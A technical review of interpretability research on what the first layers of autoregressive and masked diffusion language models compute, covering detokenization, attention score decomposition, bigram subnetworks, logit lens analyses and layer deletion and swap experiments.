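# What the First Layers of Language Models Compute, in Autoregressive and Diffusion Models

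## The parts of a transformer and what its first layers can see

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Most current language models are transformers, which pass a sequence of vectors through a stack of similar layers and compute a prediction from the last layer's output. Researchers are particularly interested in the first few layers because they turn fragments of text into something closer to words, and all later layers build on the result. Much of what these first layers can and cannot do follows from the architecture alone.

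### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary that usually holds tens of thousands of strings. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces that need not match their units of meaning. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which becomes "Liber" and "tarian". A missing space can also change the split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) includes the example of "Ralph", which can be one token with a space in front of it and two, "R" and "alph", without.

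Each token has an ID number, and an embedding table holds one row of numbers for each ID. Fetching a row is a memory read that involves no computation and doesn't depend on context, so the fragment "or" gets the same row at the end of "poor" as at the end of "error". In Meta's Llama 2 7B, each row has 4,096 numbers.

That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector which the model maintains at each position of the text. The stream does no processing of its own. Every layer takes it as input, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. One layer, or block, has two parts: an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *TokenGate* (2026) gives the standard update as

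$$a_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(h))_i, \qquad h_i' = a_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(a_i)).$$

Here $h_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ entering the block, $h$ is the vectors at all positions, and $h_i'$ is the block's output at position $i$. LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before each sublayer. After the last block, an output matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

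Papers number the blocks differently, and many start at zero. In this report, the first block is always the one that takes the embeddings as its input. When a paper numbers from zero, its "layer 0" is the first block and its "layer 1" is the second.

### One word through two blocks

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the normalized residual vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is the attention score of $j$ for $i$. A softmax turns the scores for $i$ into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. In an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from those to its left, the head attends only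 to positions up to and including $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Some recent models add a gating step. The MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Information about other words reaches an MLP only if an attention head has already written it into the residual stream at that position.

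The word "poor" shows how the parts work together. Llama 2 7B's tokenizer keeps it whole, but Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split it artificially into "po" and "or" to study how the model recombines the pieces. The input then has three positions: a beginning-of-sequence marker, "po", and "or". The vector at "or" enters the first block as just the embedding of "or". Each attention head at that position scores all three positions and mixes their values. If a head puts weight on "po", it adds a transformed copy of the "po" embedding to the stream at "or", and the MLP that follows can use both fragments. The "po" position cannot attend to "or", which comes later in the sequence, so the whole word can only form at its last fragment.

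The architecture therefore allows the model to combine "po" and "or" in the first block, but the trained model seems to combine them mostly in the second. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on a split word that it recombines badly and replaced activations at the last fragment with those from one that it recombines well. Replacing the first block's activations had no effect, but replacing the second block's attention output had a large one. A few heads in the second block carry a signal specific to "po" to the position of "or", where the block's MLP combines it with what is already in the residual stream. Near the end of the network, the vector at "or" closely resembles the one that the model computes for "poor" as a single token (a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction). Researchers call this recombining detokenization.

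### What limits the first block

The first block's attention can use only token embeddings and positions. If we ignore position, the score between a current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$ is $e_t^\top W_{QK}\, e_s$, where $e_t$ and $e_s$ are the two embeddings and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. This score is fixed for each pair of tokens, so a head's scores form a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues derived this for small attention-only models and left out layer normalization. The scores are still fixed for each pair when layer normalization is included, because the normalized embedding depends only on the token.

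The attention weight between two tokens depends on the rest of the text, because the softmax makes all the weights sum to one. But in the first block, the score between "or" and "po" cannot depend on whether the passage is about money or botany, or on whether the two tokens belong to the same word. Scores in the second block can depend on such context, because the queries and keys there are computed from the residual stream after the first block has added its output.

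Attention alone is also limited in how it can combine tokens. How much a single head attends to a source token depends on both that token and the current one, but which outputs the head then makes more likely depends only on the source token. If a head in a one-layer attention-only model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights. An MLP after the attention can treat the combinations separately because it is nonlinear and receives both tokens' contributions at once.

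Whether the first MLP does come after the attention depends on the model. The equations above describe a serial block. Some models use a parallel block, in which both sublayers take the same input:

$$h_i' = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h))_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h_i)).$$

Parallel blocks are used for speed, since the chips that share the work need to exchange results less often. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites a 15% gain in throughput in an earlier implementation, with comparable loss curves early in training. Google's PaLM also has parallel blocks, according to *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), as does *CodeFuse-13B* (2023), a model for program code. Among the models that interpretability researchers use most, the Pythia family is parallel, while GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral are serial.

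In a parallel model, the first MLP receives only the embedding, so its output depends only on the current token and can be computed in advance for the whole vocabulary. *Transformer tricks* (Graef, 2024) proposes storing these results in a table to save time. For each token, the table holds the query, the key, the value, and the sum of the embedding and the MLP's output. In Pythia-6.9B, this comes to 16,384 numbers per token. The table makes about 184.5 million weights in the first block unnecessary but increases total memory use by 6%. In a serial model such as Mistral 7B, only the queries, keys and values can be precomputed this way, because the MLP's input includes the output of the first attention heads.

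*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes the first layer as an extension of the embedding, "especially" in Pythia. This description fits the first MLP of a parallel model exactly, because "po" and "or" cannot enter the same MLP computation before the second block. It fits the first attention sublayer less well, because attention mixes positions in both parallel and sequential models.

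### How a head finds the previous token

Joining "or" to "po" is easier if a head can attend to the previous position, whatever token is there. Dot products between embeddings contain no information about order, so the model needs some encoding of position. Three such encodings are common.

GPT-2 learns a vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's embedding, so position $i$ starts as $e_i + p_i$. Multiplying out the attention score gives a token-token product, a position-position product and two mixed products. Kamoda and colleagues count six terms because they include the head's bias. A previous-token head needs the position-position term $p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^\top$ to be large when $j = i-1$. If the position vectors follow sine waves, a shift by one place is a rotation, which $W_{QK}$ can learn. The first MLP also receives position through the residual stream, so Graef's table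 no longer works, because it would need a row for every pair of token and position.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and many other recent models use, acts on queries and keys and leaves the residual stream unchanged. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The rotations partly cancel in the dot product, so the score depends on position only through the distance $i-j$. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a previous-token head from this. The head produces the same key for every token, and its query is that key rotated back by one position before RoPE is applied. In a pair of coordinates that rotates at speed $g$, the score is then proportional to $\cos(g(i-j-1))$,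 which peaks at the previous token.

The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. When a head uses this pair to find the previous token, that token scores 1, and its two neighbours (the current token and the one two places back) score 0.54. A token seven places back still scores 0.96, because it is six radians from the previous token, which is almost a full turn. To tell them apart, the head needs either long query and key vectors, which exaggerate small differences in the softmax, or several pairs turning at different speeds. The slowest pairs turn by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, so their score barely changes over a hundred tokens and can't single out the previous one. Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first block of Google's Gemma 7B, where two of the sixteen heads stand out for their use of the fast pairs. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic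 Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) also supports the link between fast pairs and position. In its intervention experiments, heads did well on positional tasks only when they had access to relatively high frequencies.

ALiBi, the third scheme, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. This favours nearby tokens regardless of the queries and keys. But the penalty is smallest for the current token, so a head that attends most to the previous token still needs queries and keys that give a token a low score with itself.

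These differences in position encoding are visible in the weights. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compared seven models and found that the strongest previous-token heads have a rotation-like structure in $W_{QK}$ in all three RoPE models and in none of the other four. Only one of the seven uses ALiBi, so the evidence for that scheme is limited.

### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model produces text in a different order from an autoregressive model. During training, a random process replaces some tokens with a mask symbol, and the model learns to restore them. To generate text, it starts with masks where the answer should go and fills them in over one or more denoising steps, each of which runs the network on the current text. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used a single step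 for some tasks and as many steps as the answer had tokens for others. A masked diffusion model can have the same parts as an autoregressive one. Further training converted the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B into Dream and LLaMA-2-7B into DiffuLLaMA, the two diffusion models in that study.

Attention in these models runs both ways. In the split word, "po" can now take information from "or" as well as the reverse, and the model can use the text after a gap in the middle of a sentence to fill it.

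The mask tokens make a bigger difference to the first block. Every masked position holds the same token, so each starts with the same embedding. With rotary positions, they also share the same value vector and, before rotation, the same query and key. The first heads' outputs at two masked positions can differ only because the visible tokens lie at different distances from each. If the whole sequence were masked, each head would average identical values and output the same vector at every position. The same would happen in every later block, so the model would make the same prediction at every position. A prompt, or even one distinct token at the start, is enough to let the predictions differ.

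The first MLP therefore has no token identity to work on at a masked position. In a parallel design, it would add the same vector at every mask and every denoising step. In a serial design, which DiffuLLaMA inherits from LLaMA-2, its input is one constant vector plus whatever the first attention heads have gathered from other positions. At positions with visible tokens, it can work much as it does in an autoregressive model. These points describe only the information available to the first block, and experiments are needed to show how trained diffusion models use it.

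### Four questions about a layer

Experiments on early layers address several questions that are easy to confuse. Some examine what information a layer contains, either in its weights or recoverable from its output. Others examine what it responds to by looking for the inputs that activate its neurons or heads most strongly. Ablation experiments remove or zero a component to test what stops working without it. Attribution methods calculate how much credit to give a component for a particular output, usually from gradients.

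Kong and colleagues use all four approaches on the same models. They use the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to intermediate activations, to see which tokens a component's output aligns with. They warn that this alignment does not prove that the component predicts those tokens. They also collect the texts that most strongly activate units in the first five blocks. Finally, they remove connections to test whether the task depends on them, and use attribution scores to choose which connections to study.

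In a parallel autoregressive model, the first MLP responds only to the current token, so it acts as a lookup table with one output vector per token. Removing it may still severely damage the model, because every later block learned to work with its output. Severe damage therefore doesn't show that the MLP does more than look up a vector. In Llama 2 7B, a serial model, Busigin and Pinter saw no effect from copying first-block activations between runs, but deleting the first MLP's output at the last fragment did considerable harm. The two runs shared that last fragment, so the MLP's contribution was probably much the same in both, and necessary in both.

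Attribution scores require the same caution. A component can get a high score because the output is sensitive to it, whether the component combined several words or passed on a constant. If the first MLP of a diffusion model gets a high score at a masked position, this cannot be because it recognized the token there, since the model has not filled it in yet.

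## Reading the parameters: attention to nearby tokens and the bigram subnetwork

The first block takes its input from the embedding table, which is a set of weights, so researchers can work out much of what the block can compute by studying the parameters. Kamoda and colleagues did this algebraically for the attention scores in the first block of GPT-2, without running the model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, kept a model's weights fixed and searched for a small subset that can predict the next token from the current token alone, using text only to choose the subset.

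### Six terms in GPT-2's first attention scores

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 12 heads each and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The first block's input at position $i$ is $e_i + p_i$, the token embedding plus the position embedding. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of this vector, divides it by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Kamoda and colleagues merged everything except the division into the query and key matrices, which doesn't change the model's output. They also dropped the bias in the keys, because it adds the same amount to every score at position $i$ and the softmax cancels it. The bias in the queries doesn't cancel, and it leaves a vector $b$. The score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

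$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W_{QK} e_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} e_j^\top + e_i W_{QK} p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

They measured how much each term matters by subtracting it from the scores and checking how much the attention weights changed. The two mixed terms, which pair a token with a position, made little difference, while the other four had a larger effect.

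The token-token term, $e_i W_{QK} e_j^\top$, measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". When the current token is "iens", "sap" has the highest token-token score in the vocabulary for head 7 (heads are numbered 0 to 11). "Al", which would complete "Aliens", comes second. For "Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens in the same head include "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse", and for "chloride" they include "aluminum" and "copper".

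These are selected examples, so Kamoda and colleagues also scored every head over the whole vocabulary. For each current token, they ranked all possible earlier tokens by the token-token term. They then checked how well the ranking picked out the tokens that often come directly before the current one in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 reached 0.88 and two other heads came close to 0.8, but four of the twelve fell below 0.5. One of those four, head 1, gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, so it does not help join "sap" to "iens".

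The term $b\,e_j^\top$ depends only on the earlier token, so it raises or lowers that token's score whatever the current token is. In head 7 it has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens receive more attention.

### How GPT-2 learned to prefer nearby tokens

The term $b\,p_j^\top$ depends only on the earlier token's position, and it rises almost linearly through most of the text. An autoregressive head can't attend past position $i$, so the highest value available to it is always at a nearby position. This resembles ALiBi's distance penalty, except that GPT-2 learned it from data. The position-position term is wavy but also high for nearby positions. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, most of the weight fell on the last few positions and the waves almost disappeared.

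They compared this prediction with the average attention weights at position 500 in real text. It matched head 7 well but not head 1. They attribute the mismatch to the size of head 1's token-token scores, which range from about −50 to 100, while its position-position scores range only from about −40 to 0. In a head like this, the tokens in the text can override a preference for nearby positions encoded in the weights.

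The first position's embedding has a very large variance, so $\sigma_j$ is large there. The position's score before normalization is negative, and dividing it by a large $\sigma_j$ brings it closer to zero, above the more negative scores of other positions. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this makes the first token an attention sink, a position that receives much attention although its content matters little. In longer texts, the rising position term can outweigh this effect. At position 1,024, the last one GPT-2 accepts, the position-position scores are flat and close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that this position received no training, because there was never a 1,025th token to predict.

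Much of this analysis depends on GPT-2's design. The terms separate because GPT-2 adds position vectors to token embeddings, but the separation is incomplete because $\sigma_i$ depends on both. With rotary encoding, there are no position vectors to split off, and a head has a different token-token table for every distance. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also have no biases in their linear layers, so the two terms with $b$ are absent. The depth of detokenization may differ too, since Busigin and Pinter found in a study of twelve models that it varies with the type of position encoding.

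The method is also hard to extend to later blocks. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses a similar split into token and position terms, but applies the version with layer normalization only to the first layer, because the input to deeper layers already mixes the outputs of earlier ones.

Even for GPT-2's first block, the attention scores don't fully explain detokenization. A head should attend to the previous token when the current token is a fragment of a word, but it doesn't need to when the token is a whole word. Kamoda and colleagues did not find what turns this attention off for whole words.

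### A mask that leaves only bigram predictions

A bigram model predicts the next token using only the current one. After "New" it gives "York" a high probability, whatever the text is about. Chang and Bergen chose this behaviour because it is about the simplest useful prediction and is defined for every input. They wanted to know whether a trained model contains a set of weights that makes bigram predictions when all the other weights are set to zero.

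Their search method is continuous sparsification. It gives each weight an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function turns into a mask value between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weight by that value. The weights stay fixed, and training changes only the mask $M$ to minimize

$$\mathrm{Loss}(M,x) = \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\ \mathrm{MaskedModel}_M(x)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}.$$

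The cross-entropy is small when the masked model's predictions for the text $x$ match the bigram distribution $P(x)$. The other term is the average mask value multiplied by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of the mask to zero. The sigmoid becomes steeper during training until nearly every mask value is close to 0 or 1 and can be rounded. The mask doesn't cover the embeddings, the output matrix or the layer-normalization parameters, so these remain in place.

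Chang and Bergen compared the masked models' surprisals with those from real bigram statistics. A surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that comes next. In eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, the best masked version's surprisals had a correlation above 0.95 with the bigram surprisals. The full models, which also use context, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.74.

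The fit stopped improving at roughly 10 million remaining weights, regardless of the model's size. In Pythia 1B, which has about 805 million weights outside its embeddings, this is around 1.2%. A subnetwork with only 1.4 million weights, or 0.17%, does almost as well, with a correlation of 0.959 compared to 0.987 for the best subnetwork in that model.

The first MLP holds more of the bigram subnetwork's weights than any other sublayer. This was true at every stage of Pythia 1B's training that Chang and Bergen examined, though the weights became more spread out later. At the end of training, the MLPs of all blocks together held 82.1% of the weights and the attention sublayers held 17.9%. Most of the attention weights were in the value and output matrices, which makes sense because a bigram prediction doesn't require looking back at other tokens.

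Bigram weights are most common in the first MLP in both Pythia and GPT-2. Pythia's first MLP runs in parallel with attention, so it receives only the current token, which is all a bigram needs. This makes it a natural place for bigrams, but the parallel design can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's blocks are serial. Some recent models add an explicit lookup table for short token sequences.

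### What breaks without the subnetwork

Chang and Bergen then did the reverse and zeroed only the bigram subnetwork. Given the start of a sentence, GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. When they instead removed a random set of weights, with the same number from each part of the model, the loss barely changed and the text stayed coherent. The subnetwork on its own produces locally plausible nonsense such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time".

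They also trained masks to find a subnetwork that imitates the full model with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, this subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Removing either subnetwork damaged the model to a similar degree.

The researchers conclude that the bigram subnetwork is necessary for reasonable predictions. The experiment shows that its weights matter far more than randomly chosen ones, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because they predict bigrams. The random sets matched the subnetwork in location but not in the size of the weights, and removing large weights may do more damage. Removing the whole first block also does severe damage, but that alone doesn't show what the block computes.

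A similar objection applies to the overlap. With few weights available, the masks trained to imitate the full model ended up closer to bigram statistics than to the model itself. Both searches therefore selected for much the same behavior, so it isn't surprising that they chose many of the same weights.

### The turn toward the next token

The residual stream at each position starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next. The logit lens is a way to follow this change. It was introduced in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, and it applies the model's final normalization and output matrix $W_U$ to the vector $h_\ell$ from an intermediate layer:

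$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

In the post, Nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so the lens turns an embedding back into roughly the token it came from. After just one block, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, and it then changed much more smoothly. Nostalgebraist had expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output.

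The original post measured this with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions but isn't a true distance. After readers pointed this out, nostalgebraist added plots that compare each layer with the input instead of the output. These plots still showed a jump after the first block, though a far smaller one. The current token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the model had clearly kept some information about it. The early guesses were sometimes nonsense.

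Chang and Bergen measured the change without decoding any tokens. After each block, they fitted one linear map from the activations to the input embeddings and another to the output activations, and calculated how much each map rotates the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the first block increased the median rotation needed to return to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation needed to reach the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The first block therefore turns the activations substantially toward the next token, but later blocks make much of the change.

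The bigram subnetworks make a similar turn in the first block, though a weaker one in Pythia 1B. Random subnetworks turn much less. This is partly expected, because a subnetwork trained to predict next tokens has to turn toward them somewhere, and many of its weights are in the first MLP.

The available tools can't settle whether the model makes a bigram prediction after its first block and then improves it, as these findings together might suggest. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works badly on several model families. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the current token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens first applies a learned linear map and shift to the vector, which corrects for differences in how layers represent the same information.

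But the learned map may compute some of the predictions itself. Chang and Bergen fitted a linear map directly from the embeddings of Pythia 1B to bigram predictions, skipping every block, and it reached a correlation of 0.936. They argue that the logit lens misses predictions in early layers, while the tuned lens may find predictions that the model never makes, so they don't claim that language models make intermediate bigram predictions.

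Results from the tuned lens fit the bigram account only loosely. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that, in a 12-block model, the lens predicts the next token correctly 3.5% of the time from the embeddings and 9.0% after the first block, compared with 39.0% for the full model. One of the early successes is "Lincoln" after "Abraham", a typical bigram. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found that the top guess after the first block of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final predictions. Common words such as "the" are likely after many different tokens, so these early guesses could reflect bigram statistics or just overall word frequency.

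### How much comes from training?

The bigram weights were already most common in the first MLP before Pythia 1B had any training, so their location can't be evidence of what the model learned. Chang and Bergen point out that the fit is worse in an untrained model. To find out why, they kept the trained embeddings and output matrix, replaced all the other weights with random ones, and trained a new mask. The table gives the correlation with bigram surprisals, without any pressure to remove weights ($\lambda = 0$).

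| What the model contains | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained blocks and embeddings, with mask | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random blocks and embeddings, with mask | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings, with mask | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

With trained embeddings, random blocks do almost as well as trained ones. The blocks are still necessary, because the embeddings and output matrix alone give a poor fit. But the blocks don't need to have learned anything about bigrams, as long as a mask selects which of their weights to keep.

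Choosing a mask is a powerful form of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), a mask raised an untrained image classifier from chance to nearly 40% accuracy. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) matched a trained network's performance by masking a random one. The mask for Pythia 1B selects only 1.4 million of 805 million weights, but it can encode about 15 million bits of information. Some of the bigram knowledge in a subnetwork may therefore come from the mask.

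The trained blocks may still matter. Without a penalty, the masks keep about half of the weights, so the table provides little evidence about very small subnetworks. A direct test would look for a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights in random blocks with trained embeddings. If it matched the bigrams much less well than the one in the trained model, training must have made the bigram computation more compact. Pythia 1B's training history suggests that this happens early in training. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 training steps, but only 0.919 by the end. They suggest that the model later reuses some of these weights for more complex predictions.

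Chang and Bergen suggest that the first MLP holds so many of the weights, even in a random model, because gradients may be larger in early layers. The penalty is the same for every mask value, so the search should favour weights that strongly affect the loss. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) measured gradients near the start of training in a 12-block model that normalizes the input to each sublayer, as GPT-2 does. The early layers received significantly larger gradients than the later ones. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, the gradient fell about eightfold from the first layer to the last.

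Both papers found the opposite pattern in models that normalize after each sublayer, where the largest gradients are in the last layers. Such models could be used to test the explanation, because their bigram weights should be closer to the end if gradient size determines where those weights are. Chang and Bergen studied only GPT-2 and Pythia, so their results can't separate the effect of gradient size from the first MLP's other advantages, such as its direct access to the current token.

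A mathematical analysis also points to the importance of the parameters outside the blocks. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied how weights grow early in training in models that have attention but no MLPs. They showed that the output matrix is at first approximately proportional to a table of bigram statistics,

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j\mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

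where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The value matrices begin to grow more slowly, and they take the same form in every layer. In these models, then, bigram knowledge first appears in the output matrix and not in the first block. The analysis can't explain the concentration in the first MLP, because the models have none.

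### What the weights leave open

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) gives a more general reason for caution. Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and output matrix of small transformers and left everything between them random. These models still learned to add ten-digit numbers and to find a value in a long list with perfect accuracy. The same random weights can therefore support very different computations, depending on the vectors that enter them. Zhong and Andreas warn that studying weight matrices without also studying the model's behaviour on natural data may be fundamentally limited.

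In trained models too, the weights alone don't show which computations the model relies on. GPT-2's weights show that head 7 would attend strongly from "iens" to "sap" if both were present, but how strongly it does so depends on the rest of the passage. The bigram subnetwork shows what some of the weights can do when the rest are set to zero. In normal use, the other weights are active and may reinforce or override its predictions. Chang and Bergen also note that different weights might be able to make the same predictions. To find out which computations a model relies on, researchers have to run it on real text and change its parts.

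## Removing and swapping layers

The most direct way to test whether a model needs a block is to remove it. Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can skip block 7 by sending the vectors that leave block 6 straight into block 8. The model still produces a prediction, and the researcher can measure how much worse it is. Lad and colleagues (2024, revised June 2025) deleted blocks one at a time in this way and also swapped neighbouring blocks.

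### Deleting one block at a time

Lad and colleagues studied 16 autoregressive models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main deletion and swapping results come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In a swap, for example, block 8 runs before block 7, so the model keeps all its weights but applies them in the wrong order. They did not retrain the models after deleting or swapping blocks.

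With layers removed or swapped, the models' most likely next token stayed the same at 72–95% of positions (top-1 accuracy). Swapping two middle blocks did less harm than deleting one of them.

The first block was an exception. Deleting it, or swapping it with the second, ruined the predictions of every model, whatever its size or family. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens instead of repeating a single one. Swapping the last two blocks did similar harm in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Scores on three benchmarks followed the same trend.

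Belrose and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2023. They measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprisal, and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. They also cite earlier work that found the first layer exceptionally important in ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections. Image classifiers have no word fragments to join, so the importance of a first layer is not by itself evidence of detokenization.

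### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used these results, together with other measurements, to propose that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Damage from deleting or swapping the first block; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from context | Linear classifiers identify a word's sense best near the middle, while the logit lens still shows uncertain predictions |
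| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint, and uncertainty falls |
| Residual sharpening | Remove weak candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them in the last few blocks |

They describe the boundaries as approximate. One block may contribute to several stages, and individual tokens may take different paths.

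Part of the evidence for the first stage is how far back the heads attend. For each block, Lad and colleagues averaged the attention weight that positions give to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places back. They also plotted the total weight on the previous five tokens against depth for the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Early blocks strongly favour nearby tokens, and the preference weakens with depth.

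We would expect this pattern from a model that joins fragments, but other explanations are possible. Nearby words are useful for grammar as well as spelling. The share of attention to nearby words could also fall in later blocks because heads there put more weight on an attention sink, not because they gather more distant information.

In a smaller test more specific to words, Lad and colleagues compared 16-token inputs that end in a four-token word, such as "circumnavigate" or "refurbishments", with inputs that don't. In one early head of Pythia 2.8B, the word's last token attended most strongly to its first. This pattern was missing from the other inputs, so the head seems to respond to words that the tokenizer has split.

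They also list attention-heavy computation as a sign of the first stage. In all 16 models, the MLP outputs grow with depth and peak near the end, which is consistent with MLPs playing a smaller role early on. But this doesn't show how large the MLP outputs are relative to the attention outputs. The residual stream may also grow with depth, in which case later MLPs would need larger outputs to have the same effect.

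The damage from deleting the first block is weaker evidence for detokenization than the attention patterns are. Lad and colleagues treat this block as an extension of the embedding and think the model starts joining tokens immediately afterwards, so on their account deleting it breaks something that happens before detokenization.

The 2025 revision goes further, saying that the first layer "is only a function of the current token", which leaves out the first attention heads. Those heads matter in at least some models. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that removing the first attention sublayer raises perplexity more than removing later ones, by a factor of up to 7.9 in Llama 2 7B. This result doesn't show what the first heads do, since removing a head that adds nearly the same vector everywhere could also raise perplexity.

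### Why damage does not measure computation

Removing the first block could do severe damage even if the block only looked up a vector for each token, as the first MLP of a parallel model does. The second block would then receive the bare embedding, a kind of input it never had during training. Its output would be wrong, and the error would spread through every later block.

Depth also affects what fraction of the residual stream a deletion removes. If block 20 is deleted, the stream entering block 21 still contains the embedding and the outputs of 19 blocks, whereas if the first block is deleted, the stream entering the second contains only the embedding. Deleting the first block can therefore do much more damage than deleting a later block that does the same amount of work.

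The swaps are the best evidence that missing computation isn't the whole problem. When the first two blocks are swapped, both still run, yet the model fails as badly as it does after a deletion. The second block now receives bare embeddings, and the first receives the second's output.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports a related test on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks. The test overwrote one block's weights with another's and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, taking the worse of the two directions for each pair. The divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, but 2.60 for the first two blocks. The first block's computation therefore differs from the second's, but this doesn't imply that the first block does more computation.

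Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, split the effect of a deletion into two parts. One is the size of the missing update and the other is how strongly the rest of the model reacts to it. If $h$ is the vector entering a block and $h^+$ the vector leaving it, the relative size of the missing update is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(h-h^+)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h^+)},$$

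where RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries. In six training runs of Pythia 160M, skipping a block changed 29.0% of the top predictions after 14,000 steps and 36.9% after 143,000. The model might seem to have become more sensitive to disturbance. But over the same period $r$ grew from 0.39 to 0.59. When Tao and colleagues rescaled the disturbances to the same relative size at both checkpoints, the later model's output changed slightly less than the earlier one's.

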